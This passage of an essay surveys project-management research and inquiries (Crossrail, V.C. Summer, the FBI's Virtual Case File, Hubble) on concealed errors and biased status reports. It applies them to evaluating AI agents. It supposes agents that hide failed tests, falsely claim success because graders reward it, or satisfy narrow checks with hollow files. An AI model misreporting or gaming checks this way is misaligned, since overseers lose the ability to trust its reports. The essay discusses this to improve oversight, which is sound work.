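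Progress on nuclear power stations in the 1970s and early 1980s often stalled, as it would near such a threshold. Ford and Taylor examined 1,370 progress reports on 52 American plants. In 37% of the reports, the plant had made no net progress since the previous one, and in 5% it had gone backwards. They offer this as possible evidence of a tipping point, but changing safety regulations explain it at least as well. Most researchers blame the regulations for the delays, and new rules can create work at a plant where nobody has made a mistake.

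Parvan, Rahmandad and Haghani, in *Inter-phase Feedbacks in Construction Projects*, have better evidence that errors spread from one phase to the next. They took the records of 30 university building projects with budgets between $0.5 million and $60 million, and fitted a model of design and construction to 15 of them. In the best fit, undiscovered design errors led to more construction errors. Switching this effect on raised the average cost of the simulated projects by only 1%, but the standard deviation of cost by 25%. Inherited errors therefore seem to do little harm to a typical building project but a lot to a few. The earlier simulation of IT projects, in which one fault spread through connected components, had a similar but more extreme result.

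The strength of the effect is very uncertain. Parvan and colleagues' best estimate was 2.5 on their scale, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.2. The university finished each design before construction started, partly to avoid this kind of problem, so errors may well spread more in projects whose phases overlap.

### The 90% syndrome

*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) applies the rework cycle to a common delay in which a project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after roughly twice the planned time. A senior manager at one company told the researchers that its products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%.

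Ford and Sterman studied two chip projects at a semiconductor firm, which they call Rattlesnake and Python. Rattlesnake's plan allowed 34 weeks and no repeated work. By week 34 the project was apparently 79% complete, but tests of the first prototype had revealed major problems, and tests of the second revealed more. The team finished in week 81. Python was 73% complete at its 39-week deadline. Progress then slowed from 1.8% a week to 0.9%, and the project finished in week 69. Neither project had reached 90% by its deadline, so the syndrome's name is loose, but both made respectable progress at first and then took a long time to finish.

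Tarek Abdel-Hamid's earlier explanation was that software managers underestimate a project's size and discover design flaws only when testing begins. Ford and Sterman wanted a theory that also covered projects whose size was clear from the start.

In Ford and Sterman's model, each phase of a project has its own rework cycle. Staff check their work before passing it on, but they miss some errors, and the next phase builds on them. When testers find a short circuit in a prototype chip, for example, they have to trace it and agree on a remedy with the designers. The designers correct and recheck the design, and others then revise the layout, make new masks, build another prototype and test it again. Each step takes a minimum amount of time, however many people are available. The simulated project stalled even with more than enough staff, so hiring more people would do little for a project delayed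 in this way.

Many firms overlap the phases to save time, so designers start before the specifications are complete. This makes the syndrome worse, because people in later phases do much of their work before anyone has had a chance to find the errors in what they were given. Overlap still saved time in the simulations, but with diminishing returns. Increasing it by 50% cut the duration by 22%, and a further increase of the same size cut it by only another 6%.

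The first increase also raised the errors left in the finished product from 5% to 6.7% of the project's scope, while total effort fell from 1.55 to 1.27 times the original scope. A manager who looked only at time and effort would have judged the change a success.

Ford and Sterman assumed that checks become less effective as overlap increases, and part of the loss of quality follows from that assumption. Interviews at a large manufacturer gave them reasons for it. Engineers under deadline pressure said they analyzed how parts might fail less thoroughly, or postponed the analysis to the next prototype. "We just don't have time to do it," one explained. The assumption seems plausible, but the simulation can't confirm it.

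### Errors that teams keep to themselves

Sometimes teams know about rework that the people in charge of the project have not discovered. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) takes its title from the nickname for the weekly meetings of team leaders at a defence contractor. All of the leaders were behind schedule and kept quiet about it. Each hoped that another team would have to admit its delay first, which would delay the whole project and give the rest time to catch up without taking the blame.

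Ford and Sterman describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. A team leader who admits a problem may take the blame for the whole delay, and one who exposes another team's problem invites retaliation. If everyone keeps quiet, the schedule stays the same and nobody is blamed for the time being. Cooperating in this way damages the project, whereas in most prisoner's dilemmas cooperation would leave all the participants better off. The silence also gets easier to sustain as the same people work together on one project after another.

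To see how much damage concealment does, the researchers simulated the Python project first without it and then with every team except the final testers hiding all the errors it knew about. With concealment, the project appeared to be ahead for most of the original schedule. Reported progress later fell for ten weeks as testers found what the other teams had hidden. The project finished 15 weeks later than it did without concealment. Total work rose from 134% of the original scope to 200%, and the errors left in the product rose from less than 1% of scope to 6.8%.

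Concealment also cancelled much of the benefit of overlapping the phases. Having 50% more overlap saved almost 30 weeks when teams were open about errors, but only 11 weeks when they concealed all of them.

Agents may not share the motives behind the liar's club, but concealing an error does the same damage whatever the motive. The model treats a concealed error the same way as one that a check missed, because in both cases the next team receives faulty work as if it were sound. A subagent that returns a result without mentioning a failed test would have the same effect.

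### What a good fit can show

The simulated progress of Python closely matches the real project's, including the stall. Ford and Sterman conclude that the dependencies between phases are enough to cause the syndrome. But to get that match, they had to estimate how much known rework the teams were concealing, and they chose half. Their fieldwork suggested the share is often higher, but they didn't measure it directly for Python. They also relied on staff to estimate how much design work could begin with incomplete specifications, and the staff disagreed. The marketing representative and the product architect thought designers could start early, while the designer and the design manager thought designers needed most of the specifications first.

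A weaker version of their conclusion still holds. Without any concealment, the simulated project would have finished in about week 62, still 23 weeks late. So in the model, dependencies account for most of the delay, and concealment adds to it. One project isn't enough to show that the same is true elsewhere.

Different causes can also produce the same total. Suppose a project planned as 1,000 tasks ended up needing 1,429 tasks' worth of work. The team may have worked at a quality of 0.7, or of only 0.54 if each correction took half the effort of the original task. Or the team may have made no mistakes and the client added 429 tasks. Records of the project's progress can narrow down the possibilities, but only if they show when each error arose and when someone found it.

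The Ingalls dispute was about this distinction. GAO's *The Secretary of the Navy's Proposal to Use Public Law 85-804* attributes the extra costs partly to the Navy's actions and partly to the contractor's over-optimistic estimates. Cooper's model gave both sides a figure for the Navy's share that they could negotiate over. The settlement shows that the figure was persuasive, but not that it was correct.

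Ford and Taylor had even less data, too little to fit their model to a particular project. They chose reasonable values for a hypothetical project and compared its simulated progress with that of a nuclear reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee. The reactor was 49% complete around its original deadline in 1977 and 61% complete when its owner cancelled it in 1995. The resemblance shows that a tipping point could produce such a history, but it is weak evidence that a tipping point caused the one at Watts Bar.

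A stricter check is to fit a model to some projects and use it to predict others. Parvan and colleagues did this with 15 building projects they had held back. They ran the model for each project with hundreds of plausible combinations of error rates, working speeds and discovery delays, then compared the range of results with the actual cost and completion date. The actual outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should have.

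This is a good result, because a model with 93 fitted parameters could easily have matched the first 15 projects and failed on the rest. But the predicted ranges were wide. For one project, the average predicted construction finish was month 46, with a standard deviation of about 12 months, and construction actually finished in month 66. The test also doesn't show that the model has the causes right. A model with no link between design errors and construction errors might have predicted almost as well, since that link changes the average cost so little.

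### What to record in an agent's run

Though the fitted numbers are shaky, the models identify three quantities that a final score does not capture. The first is the quality of each step, meaning the share of steps that are right before the agent has made any repairs. Two runs can end with equally good software, one because the agent made few mistakes and the other because it made many and fixed them. The second run costs more, and it is more likely to fail on a task where errors are harder to spot. (Benchmarks have begun to measure error rates per step in agents.)

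Evaluators should measure the delay until discovery in steps as well as hours, because the damage depends on how much the agent builds on an error before noticing it. They should also include errors the agent never finds, with a delay of at least the rest of the run. If they average the delay over only the errors the agent found, an agent that catches trivial mistakes quickly and misses all the serious ones will score well.

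Several times during a run, evaluators should also compare reported progress with verified progress, which is the share of the work that an independent check finds done and correct. Cooper's client with the lost year would have learned far more from an inspection at the start of that year than from one at the end of the project.

All of this is easier with agents than with shipyards. Evaluators can save a copy of an agent's files at any point and inspect it without interrupting the work. They can also go back to a saved point, correct one error and let the agent continue, and they can repeat this several times. Comparing those runs with ones in which the error remains would show how much the error affected the work. Cooper could only simulate what would have happened without the Navy's changes.

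## Surveys and experiments on biased status reports

Cooper's models show how much a status report, a statement of progress from the people doing or managing the work, can overstate what has been done. They don't show how often the people writing the reports know they are overstating it. Since the late 1990s a small group of information systems researchers, many of them working with Mark Keil of Georgia State University, have tried to find out by surveying project staff, interviewing auditors and asking volunteers to imagine themselves on failing projects. Nearly all of their evidence concerns IT projects.

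Much of this research starts from the "mum effect", people's greater reluctance to pass on bad news than good news. The psychologists Rosen and Tesser coined the term in 1970, after observing the effect in a laboratory experiment. Park (2007) notes in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* that later experiments found it in many settings. People may keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the recipient or to follow social norms.

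One example is CONFIRM, a reservation system that Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and a technology partner tried to build together. It failed at a cost of $125 million. Senior managers said they were surprised by the true state of the project and blamed employees for hiding it. Several team members had apparently known about the problems.

### How often managers slant their reports

The best-known figure comes from work by Snow, Keil and Wallace with 56 project managers. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) summarises their finding that 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects are biased, with optimistic slants twice as common as pessimistic ones. Out of 100 such reports, about 40 make the project look better than the manager believes it is, 20 make it look worse and 40 match the manager's view.

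It would be a mistake to treat 60% as a measured rate, or to apply it to projects that aren't high-risk. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), an article for executives, says that the researchers reviewed the managers' records. The journal paper instead describes a simulation model, which drew on the managers and a few risk experts, and an open-ended survey question. Records might have allowed a comparison between reports and real progress, but survey answers show only what managers say about their reporting. Keil and his co-authors write that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

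### Errors, omissions and lost warnings

A report can be too optimistic because its writer is mistaken, because the writer deliberately leaves something out, or because warnings disappear as others summarise the report for senior managers. Those managers may see the same document in all three cases.

Undiscovered rework is one reason managers misjudge how complete a project is. Snow and Keil's 2002 model, *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, separates such errors from bias, the slant managers add when they report what they believe. If a project is 50% complete and its manager believes it is 60% complete but reports 70%, error and bias each add ten percentage points. In the model, the combined effect of error and bias could be very large, and it depended heavily on the bias.

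Error and bias can also cancel out. Keil and his co-authors suggest that pessimists write the most accurate reports because their bias offsets their misjudgements. Comparing a report with the facts therefore doesn't reveal whether its writer was candid, since a sincere report can be wrong and a biased one can be roughly right.

The best evidence on deliberate omission comes from a field study of nine IT projects in one US state. Keil and colleagues conducted 118 interviews with 95 people, including managers, programmers, users and contractors. A state board audited the projects and could block their funding. When the researchers selected them, the board rated eight "green", or routine, and one "yellow". The interviews revealed misreporting on all but one of the nine projects.

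Much of the biased reporting involved no outright lie. On one project, managers kept releasing software on the promised dates but quietly removed functions from each release. Interviewees believed that the auditors checked only whether something arrived on time. Another team reported its project as complete while about $150,000 of work remained, and moved that work into later "phases" too small for the board to oversee. A third team gave the auditors a training plan that could not fit the schedule. The plan included the figures needed to see this, but the supervisor didn't mark the problem as a risk, and the auditors didn't do the arithmetic.

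An evaluator who checked that training plan line by line would find nothing false. Other tactics went beyond omission. One interviewee described projects that kept two sets of books, one with the real costs and dates and another with padded figures for the auditors.

There is less evidence on warnings that get lost in summaries. On one of the state projects, team leaders passed on only what they considered relevant to their own team, so the agency's executives never got a full picture. An observer said the only way to find out what was happening was to talk to people in the hall. Losses like this can add up even if everyone means well. If a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each has an 80% chance of including it in its summary, the warning has only a 41% chance of reaching the top.

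Sometimes a person in the middle stops the warning on purpose. *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) quotes an auditor whose team kept reporting problems while the head of information systems told the chief executive there were none. The effect on the chief executive was the same as if the warnings had been lost by accident. None of these studies measured how many warnings are stopped deliberately and how many are lost by accident.

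### Whether checking helps

If people hide problems because they can get away with it, closer checking should make them more honest. A survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, which the Association for Information Systems lists under Anandasivam and Premm, offers some support for this. It found that biased reporting was more likely on projects that were large, important or lacked controls.

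In the state study, many project staff thought the auditors were unfair and their questions useless, so they told the auditors as little as possible. The auditors took this for incompetence or deceit and asked for more information. In one meeting, an auditor asked whether there was a schedule showing which counties would get the new system next. The team knew the order but had not set the dates, and its project manager answered "no". The auditors concluded that the agency had no plan. Keil and his co-authors call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust and argue that more scrutiny can produce more misreporting.

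The interviews make the cycle believable, but the board audited all nine projects, so there are no unaudited projects to compare them with. Reports might have been even worse without the board. On one project, the threat of an external audit at the agency's expense led managers to improve their reporting, and the auditors eventually relaxed. On the one project with no misreporting, staff had met with the auditors and agreed on expectations. The board also sponsored the research, which may have made some interviewees cautious despite a promise of anonymity.

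The auditors' choice of what to check seems to have mattered as much as how thoroughly they checked it. Checking release dates gave managers a reason to release something on each date, whether or not it did what they had promised.

### Blame, deadlines and the fate of messengers

Interviews can't easily separate the effect of blame from other influences on a project, so researchers have also used role-play. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much harm a project's failure would do and how much wrongdoing the participants had observed. They drew on a theory of whistle-blowing in which people first decide whether a problem ought to be reported, then whether reporting it is their responsibility, and finally whether they are willing to report it.

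In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) used the same theory to study blame and time pressure. According to Park's dissertation, 159 students imagined finding major defects in a software module. Some read that an outside vendor had built the module and would take the blame for any delay, while others read that the module was their own responsibility. Delivery was due in either one month or twelve. All the students read that they could lose their job if found responsible for a delay.

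Students were more willing to tell the boss about the problem when the vendor was at fault. A close deadline also made them more willing, but only indirectly, by making them feel that someone ought to report the problem and that it was their job to do so. The deadline result is hard to interpret, because students who were told that a month remained also read that the defects threatened to delay delivery, while those told that a year remained read that there was little risk of delay. The possible delay may have influenced them more than the date.

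Park's model explained 32% of the variation in willingness to report, and two earlier experiments had explained 24% and 38%. These modest figures rest partly on correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, because the researchers could assign students a deadline but had to ask them how responsible they felt. The theory's claim about responsibility has not held up well. In *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly and found that people who felt more responsible for reporting were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the opposite of the original finding.

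Role-play is good for testing whether one detail changes what people say they would do, because the rest of the story can stay the same. It is a poor guide to how often they would actually do it. The students' average willingness to report the defects immediately was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, but their boss was imaginary, so they risked nothing by saying they would speak up.

Surveys ask people about real bosses, but they rely on people remembering that they misreported and being willing to admit it. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers about their reports to the executive in charge. Managers were more likely to slant reports optimistically when the executive had more power over their careers, and they misreported more when they trusted the executive less. In another survey, of about 250 people on state government projects, those who took more risks or had higher career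 ambitions misreported more. Misreporting was also more common in workplaces that tolerated self-interest than in those where staff followed strict rules. These are correlations, and in some cases the cause could run the other way. For example, a manager who has hidden problems for months may come to distrust the executive who keeps asking about them.

*The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) surveyed senders and recipients of status reports and found that better reporting went with better outcomes. Poor reporting may well damage projects, but people on failing projects also have more to hide, which could produce the same correlation.

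Fear of punishment comes up repeatedly in Keil's 1998 interviews with 42 information systems auditors. One said that telling an executive to cancel a favourite project would be "career suicide". Another wrote report after report about a troubled project, until the company thanked the auditor over lunch and ended the working relationship. Others spoke up and kept their jobs, and some of them credited the support of senior management. The auditors had volunteered for a follow-up to an earlier survey, so people with a story to tell may be overrepresented.

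People who speak up are sometimes ignored, which Keil calls the "deaf effect". Outside consultants gave a clear warning in March 2013 about HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that the US government launched that October. Some senior White House officials reportedly heard about the warning in April, but some lawmakers said that Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. When managers ignore warnings, employees have less reason to risk giving them.

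### An agent with no career to protect

These studies are about people, so applying their findings to AI agents is an inference until agents are measured directly, which a later section covers. Training could produce similarly biased reports even though an agent has no job to lose.

Suppose that, during reinforcement learning, a grader gives one point for a claim of success that seems true, zero for a claim it finds to be false, and 0.3 for an honest admission that the work is unfinished. On a task the agent can't finish, false claims score higher on average than honest admissions unless the grader catches at least 70% of them. If a false claim that is caught scores minus one instead of zero, the threshold falls to 35%. Raising the score for honest admissions to 0.6, without that penalty, lowers the threshold from 70% to 40%. The grader's ability to check claims and its treatment of bad news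 therefore matter here too, even if the agent feels no fear.

Training against a narrow check could also go wrong the way the state's audits did. If the grader only confirms that every promised file exists, an agent can get full marks with files that do very little.

An agent can also be mistaken without any such incentive. It may write a faulty test, see its code pass, and report that the code works, which is consistent with the information it has. Rewards for apparent success could make these mistakes more common if they teach agents to stop checking once the work looks finished.

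Warnings can also get lost in an agent's run. A subagent may mention a failed test in a long message that the main agent reduces to one line. In long runs, the harness may also replace older parts of the record with a summary, because a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given warning, the warning has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries in a row.

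An agent's logs can help to tell these causes apart. If an agent reported that all tests passed while a test failure was still in the text available to it, a lost warning can't be the explanation. If the failure appears in a subagent's message but not in the summary that replaced it, the warning was lost at that point. Evaluators can also test for something like the effect of blame by placing the same defect in code the agent wrote and in code it received from someone else, then comparing how often it reports each.

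## Official inquiries into four troubled projects

Official inquiries sometimes reveal what a particular manager knew on a particular day, because auditors and legislators can obtain emails, draft briefings and test records that few companies would show to an academic. Surveys can establish that managers slant their reports, but they seldom provide this detail. Inquiries into a London railway, a nuclear power station, an FBI computer system and the Hubble Space Telescope each document a different way that a project went wrong while the people in charge believed, or claimed, that it was going well.

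### Crossrail's nearly finished parts

Crossrail is the railway under central London now known as the Elizabeth line. In 2010 its sponsors, the Department for Transport and Transport for London (TfL), set a budget of £14.8 billion and an opening date of December 2018 for the central section. At the end of August 2018, Crossrail Ltd, the TfL subsidiary in charge of the work, announced that it would miss that date. The section opened in May 2022. *Crossrail* (2021), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, put the expected cost at £18.9 billion. That was 28% over the 2010 budget, but only 19% over the £15.9 billion the government announced in 2007.

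At the time of the announcement, Crossrail Ltd described the project as 95% complete. Wild (2023) argues in *Project leadership* that the true figure was much lower. Mark Wild became chief executive that November, so he had no stake in making his predecessors' numbers look good, but records from the following months support him. Contractors had installed less than half of the station systems by February 2019, according to his letter in Building's *Mark Wild says jobs such as M&E on London sites still way behind*. By March, according to the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019), Crossrail Ltd had run 116 tests of the trains and signalling against a target of 270, and had completed 27% of the early-stage test certificates for station equipment.

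The 95% figure mainly measured construction. To open the central section, engineers also had to get about 500,000 assets, such as platform doors and fire safety systems, working together, and changing one could mean testing others again. They also needed about 200,000 documents to show that the railway was safe, but managers had left these documents out of their progress measures. Crossrail Ltd had planned to check about 10% of them. The new managers checked them all and found that many were incomplete. Tests also revealed work that nobody had done, equipment that didn't match its documentation, and faulty fire doors. In an extreme case of the 90% syndrome, Crossrail Ltd reported Paddington station as 94% complete in October 2018, three and a half years before it opened.

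Replacing Crossrail's managers didn't immediately fix its forecasts. In April 2019 the new team promised to open the central section between October 2020 and March 2021, based on a plan with about 300 activities. By August the detailed version had more than 10,000. Contractors met only about 30% of their milestones through 2019 and early 2020, but Crossrail Ltd kept assuming they would work faster. It attributed just 15% of the cost increase after April 2019 to the pandemic. The new managers had good reason to be cautious, but they had inherited information that overstated how much work was complete.

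### What Crossrail's sponsors could have seen

There were signs of the delay well before it shocked the public in August 2018. From September 2016, Crossrail Ltd's own estimate of its financial risks exceeded its central reserve. By March 2018 the reserve was £220 million and the estimated risks were £475 million. In February 2018 the programme director told the sponsors that simply adding up the main contractors' own schedules would give an end date in 2020.

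Even by the reassuring figures, the project was running late. The board's minutes from 1 February 2018 record the project as 90.1% complete, and those from late March record progress of 0.8 percentage points in a four-week period, exactly as planned. At that pace, the remaining 9.9% would have taken until about January 2019, a month after the planned opening date.

Frequent changes to the plan made such signs easier to miss. Crossrail Ltd reset its main schedule in 2016, 2017 and 2018, each time keeping the December 2018 opening date. In December 2017 Paddington station was 81% complete against a planned 94%. The January reset closed this gap by revising the plan, but by March the station was behind the new plan too.

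The sponsors also had an independent reviewer, the engineering firm Jacobs. The London Assembly's *Derailed* (2019) compares its warnings with what others heard. The messages from March 2018 are typical:

| Date | Who received or discussed it | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The sponsors, from Jacobs | Almost no spare time, and a high risk of missing the key dates |
| 20 March | TfL's board | A revised schedule leads to opening in December |
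| 22 March | The sponsors' own board | Transport department officials note how stark Jacobs's assessment is |
| 26 March | The Mayor of London | Opening is "on target", though further improvement is needed |
| 29 March | Crossrail Ltd's board | Good progress on nearly all contracts |

Emails obtained by the London Assembly show that Mike Brown, TfL's commissioner, deleted a passage about the ambitious timetable and lack of spare time from a February draft of the mayor's weekly briefing. He also removed a mention of a risk to the testing schedule. TfL denied that he had "watered down" the information, according to Railnews' *Report says Crossrail warnings were ‘watered down’* (2019). The drafts don't show why Brown made these deletions, but they are better evidence than later interviews because the people writing them didn't yet know how the project would turn out.

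Softened briefings can't be the whole explanation, because the sponsors received Jacobs's warnings directly and their officials remarked on how serious they were. The sponsors still accepted Crossrail Ltd's assurances, partly because they had given the company so much independence that they had few ways to intervene.

Wild's team interviewed more than 100 leaders from the project and its suppliers in early 2019. The overwhelming majority said they had known the opening date was in trouble but couldn't see beyond their own part of the work. By then the failure was public, so some may have remembered more doubt than they had felt.

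A better measure would have been the share of required tests passed by the connected railway, reported separately from construction. That share would have been close to zero for most of the project. Crossrail Ltd tried to test trains and signalling early in 2018, but the software wasn't ready, so it learned little, and the testing took time and space away from the builders. Early integration tests are much less disruptive when an agent is building software, because evaluators can run them on a saved copy of its files. If the agent reports that nine of ten modules are finished but the copy can't complete a single task from start to finish, the nine modules are weak evidence of progress.

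### V.C. Summer's confidential review

The owners of V.C. Summer, a nuclear power station in South Carolina, commissioned an independent review and kept it confidential. The owners were SCANA's subsidiary South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper. They started building two reactors there in 2013 and abandoned both on 31 July 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

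The owners had brought in Bechtel, a large engineering company, in 2015. Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) describes construction plans that didn't reflect the project's actual state and designs that builders often couldn't follow as issued. The report was marked "strictly confidential", but the state's governor published it in September 2017 over the objections of Santee Cooper's lawyers (World Nuclear News, *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*).

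Bechtel had also analysed the schedule, but that analysis was not in the final report. Investors who sued SCANA allege in their *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2018) that its executives knew by October 2015 of problems that would delay the reactors well past 2020. According to Utility Dive, SCE&G still kept telling state regulators that it would finish by December 2020, the deadline for federal tax credits. The regulators added more than $800 million to the project's budget.

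SCANA's spokesman told Utility Dive that the schedule analysis was "too cursory and superficial to be of any use". He complained that Bechtel had drawn up a sample schedule based on its experience of earlier projects instead of using the contractors' actual one. This objection is weak because the contractors' schedule was itself in doubt, and Bechtel's method was a simple form of reference class forecasting. Even a rough analysis of that kind could show that the completion date was implausible, though it couldn't identify which pipes would be late.

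A complaint by investors contains only one side's allegations, but in this case the US Securities and Exchange Commission also sued SCANA and two former executives in 2020 for misleading investors about the project. Kevin Marsh, the company's former chief executive, later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with the project and was sentenced to two years in prison.

People outside the company could also have worked out, at least by the end, that the schedule was in trouble. In spring 2017 SCE&G reported that the whole project was more than 64% complete, according to World Nuclear News' *Summer plant construction progress continues*. But ANS Nuclear Cafe's *SCANA Updates on V.C. Summer as Westinghouse Reorganizes* (2017) gives separate figures for each type of work through February. Engineering was 95.5% complete and procurement 87.3%, but construction was only 33.7%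 complete and startup work 8.3%.

Construction of the first reactor had begun 47 months earlier, so the builders had averaged about 0.7 percentage points of progress a month. To finish by December 2020, they needed to average more than 1.4 points a month, twice their earlier pace, and that left no time for final testing. At the old pace, construction would have lasted until late 2024. The workforce had grown by about 30% in the ten months to February, but even at a pace 30% faster, construction would have lasted until early 2023.

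An agent's overall completion figure can mislead in the same way if reading the instructions, drafting a plan and producing something that works all count equally toward it. Evaluators should ask for a separate figure for each and project it forward at its past rate of progress.

At V.C. Summer, executives also withheld an independent warning, a problem that better measures of progress would not have solved. To see whether agents do this, evaluators could have a reviewing subagent report a known fault to the main agent, then check whether the warning appears in the final report. They should also send the results of their own checks directly to the people relying on the work, rather than through the agent.

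### Virtual Case File's changing requirements

The FBI began a programme called Trilogy in mid-2001 to replace its ageing computers, networks and case management software. The new case management system, Virtual Case File, was due in December 2003. More than a year later, the contractor, SAIC, had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, an FBI official said in Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The FBI abandoned the system a few months later, after spending about $170 million on it.

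The fullest account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005). The FBI first wanted a web interface for its existing case system. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it decided to replace that system, and it kept changing the requirements while SAIC was building the replacement. The contract had no formal points at which the FBI had to decide whether to continue, and no penalties for missing a deadline. Trilogy's total cost rose from about $380 million to $581 million.

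Trilogy's managers also changed often. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later told Congress that 15 people held key technology management posts on the project between November 2001 and February 2005, including five who served as the FBI's chief information officer. Each new manager had to learn what the previous one had agreed to.

Changing requirements can stall a project even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a system has 1,000 requirements and the team completes 50 a month, so it expects to finish in 20 months. If the client changes 3% of the requirements each month, some finished work becomes obsolete, and the project takes about 30 months. If the client changes 5% a month, the team never quite finishes, because work eventually becomes obsolete about as fast as the team completes it. After 20 months, the team has met 64% of the current requirements, but a progress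 report that counts everything it has ever completed would show 100%.

In testimony for the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 109-76*), SAIC, whose product the FBI had rejected, blamed the FBI's constant changes. An arbitrator examined 59 disputed faults in the version that SAIC delivered in December 2003, and attributed 19 to changes by the FBI and 40 to errors by SAIC. Unstable requirements were therefore only part of the explanation, but they made it harder to assign responsibility because the two sides first had to agree on what SAIC should have built.

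Some of this was visible a year before the deadline. In a December 2002 audit, the Inspector General criticized how the FBI managed its technology spending and singled out Trilogy, according to Government Executive's *Inspector general blames top FBI officials for technology failures* (2002). The auditors found that the FBI hadn't set up adequate review boards to choose its investments and check that projects were meeting their goals on time. Weak oversight didn't prove that Trilogy would fail, since many badly supervised projects still produce something useful.

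With a numbered record of the requirements, including the date and author of every change, the FBI could have seen each month how much of the latest version worked and how much finished work the changes had made obsolete.

Evaluators of agents also need the same record of authorised changes to tell whether an agent followed its user's instructions or drifted from its goal. An agent's user is entitled to change their mind, as the FBI was. If a user sends a dozen clarifications over three weeks, the finished work may look very different from the original request and still be exactly what the user wanted.

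### The Hubble mirror's faulty test

Perkin-Elmer polished the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4-metre main mirror in 1980 and 1981. The company measured its work with great care but relied on an inaccurate device. On 27 June 1990, two months after launch, NASA announced that the $1.5 billion telescope couldn't focus properly.

The main mirror needed a curve slightly different from a sphere's. To check the curve, technicians shone light onto the mirror through a reflective null corrector, a device with two small mirrors and a lens. The corrector distorts the light so that a main mirror of exactly the right shape cancels the distortion, and the returning light forms a pattern of straight lines. If the lines bend, polishers can tell from the pattern where to remove more glass.

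NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault to a lens that was 1.3 millimetres out of position in the corrector, the device used to test the mirror's shape. Technicians had set the lens's distance with a laser and a metal measuring rod. The cap on the end of the rod had lost some of its non-reflective coating, and the laser reflected from the bare patch instead of from the rod. The polishers then worked very precisely towards the wrong shape, and further polishing against the same test could only have brought the mirror closer to it. The finished mirror was too flat at its edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre, which was enough to blur the telescope's images.

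Two other devices showed the error before the mirror left the factory. Perkin-Elmer had built one, an inverse null corrector, to check the main corrector. Staff had used the other, a refractive null corrector, for the earlier, rougher polishing and used it again at the end to measure the mirror's curvature. They discounted both results because they considered the main corrector more accurate.

It was designed to be more accurate, but a less accurate instrument can still reveal a large error in a better one. A kitchen scale accurate to within 50 grams can show that a laboratory balance is off by a kilogram. The right response to such a discrepancy is to find its cause, whichever instrument is supposed to be better.

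The failure was therefore visible in 1981, but only to people who saw the test data. The *OPTI 521 synopsis* (2016), a university course summary of the NASA inquiry, notes that a tight budget ruled out full independent testing, and that competitive, organisational, cost and schedule pressures limited how much test information reached qualified reviewers. John Mangus, a member of the investigating panel, said that engineers had been discouraged from raising potential problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws*. That sounds like the mum effect, in which people withhold bad news, but the staff who discounted the results seem to have believed there was no problem to report.

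One cheap, independent test of the finished mirror would have been enough to catch the error, provided someone had to explain any disagreement between tests before the mirror left the factory. The same applies to agents, which often write both a program and its tests. Suppose an agent assumes that a file of distances is in kilometres when it is in miles. If its tests make the same assumption, they will all pass, however many it writes. A rough comparison with the known distance between two cities would reveal the mistake. Evaluators could supply an independent check of this kind and record what the agent does when the check conflicts with its own tests. It might investigate, mention the conflict and carry on, or dismiss the less convenient result.

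### Hindsight and missing comparisons

All four failures look avoidable now, partly because the inquiries have picked out the warnings that turned out to be right. In early 2018, Crossrail's sponsors had warnings from Jacobs and many reassuring reports. To judge how much weight to give the warnings, they would have needed Jacobs's track record. If Jacobs had warned of a high risk before ten earlier milestones and Crossrail Ltd had met nine of them, ignoring the eleventh warning would have been a reasonable mistake. The London Assembly's comparison covers only the months before the failure, so it can't show how reliable Jacobs's earlier warnings had been.

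Other reviewers missed the problem at the time. In 2014 the National Audit Office credited Crossrail Ltd with a good start, while noting that success depended on managing the risks. The Department for Transport's *Sponsoring a Major Project* (2024) acknowledges that outside scrutiny failed to reveal the scale of the risks, and that many of the difficulties became clearer only in hindsight. The department was reviewing its own project and had some reason to prefer that conclusion, but the 2014 audit makes it more believable.

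Inquiries also start from failures, and few governments would pay for a similar investigation of a railway that opened on time. Suppose that nine in ten failed projects had ignored a serious warning, but so had eight in ten successful ones. If 30% of all projects failed, those that ignored a warning would fail about 33% of the time, so ignoring a warning would predict very little.

Crossrail allows a rough comparison between two stages of the same project. Its "can do" culture received much of the blame for missing its planned 2018 opening, but Wild also credits that culture with the project's early success, when the same company dug 42 kilometres of tunnel under London. Optimism may suit tunnelling better than integrating software, or the tunnellers may have been better at their jobs.

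V.C. Summer can also be compared with the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which used the same Westinghouse reactor design and had many of the same problems. Vogtle's owners finished it in 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. The shared problems were evidently enough to cause large cost overruns, but whether they ended a project depended on other things, such as how much more the owners were willing to pay.

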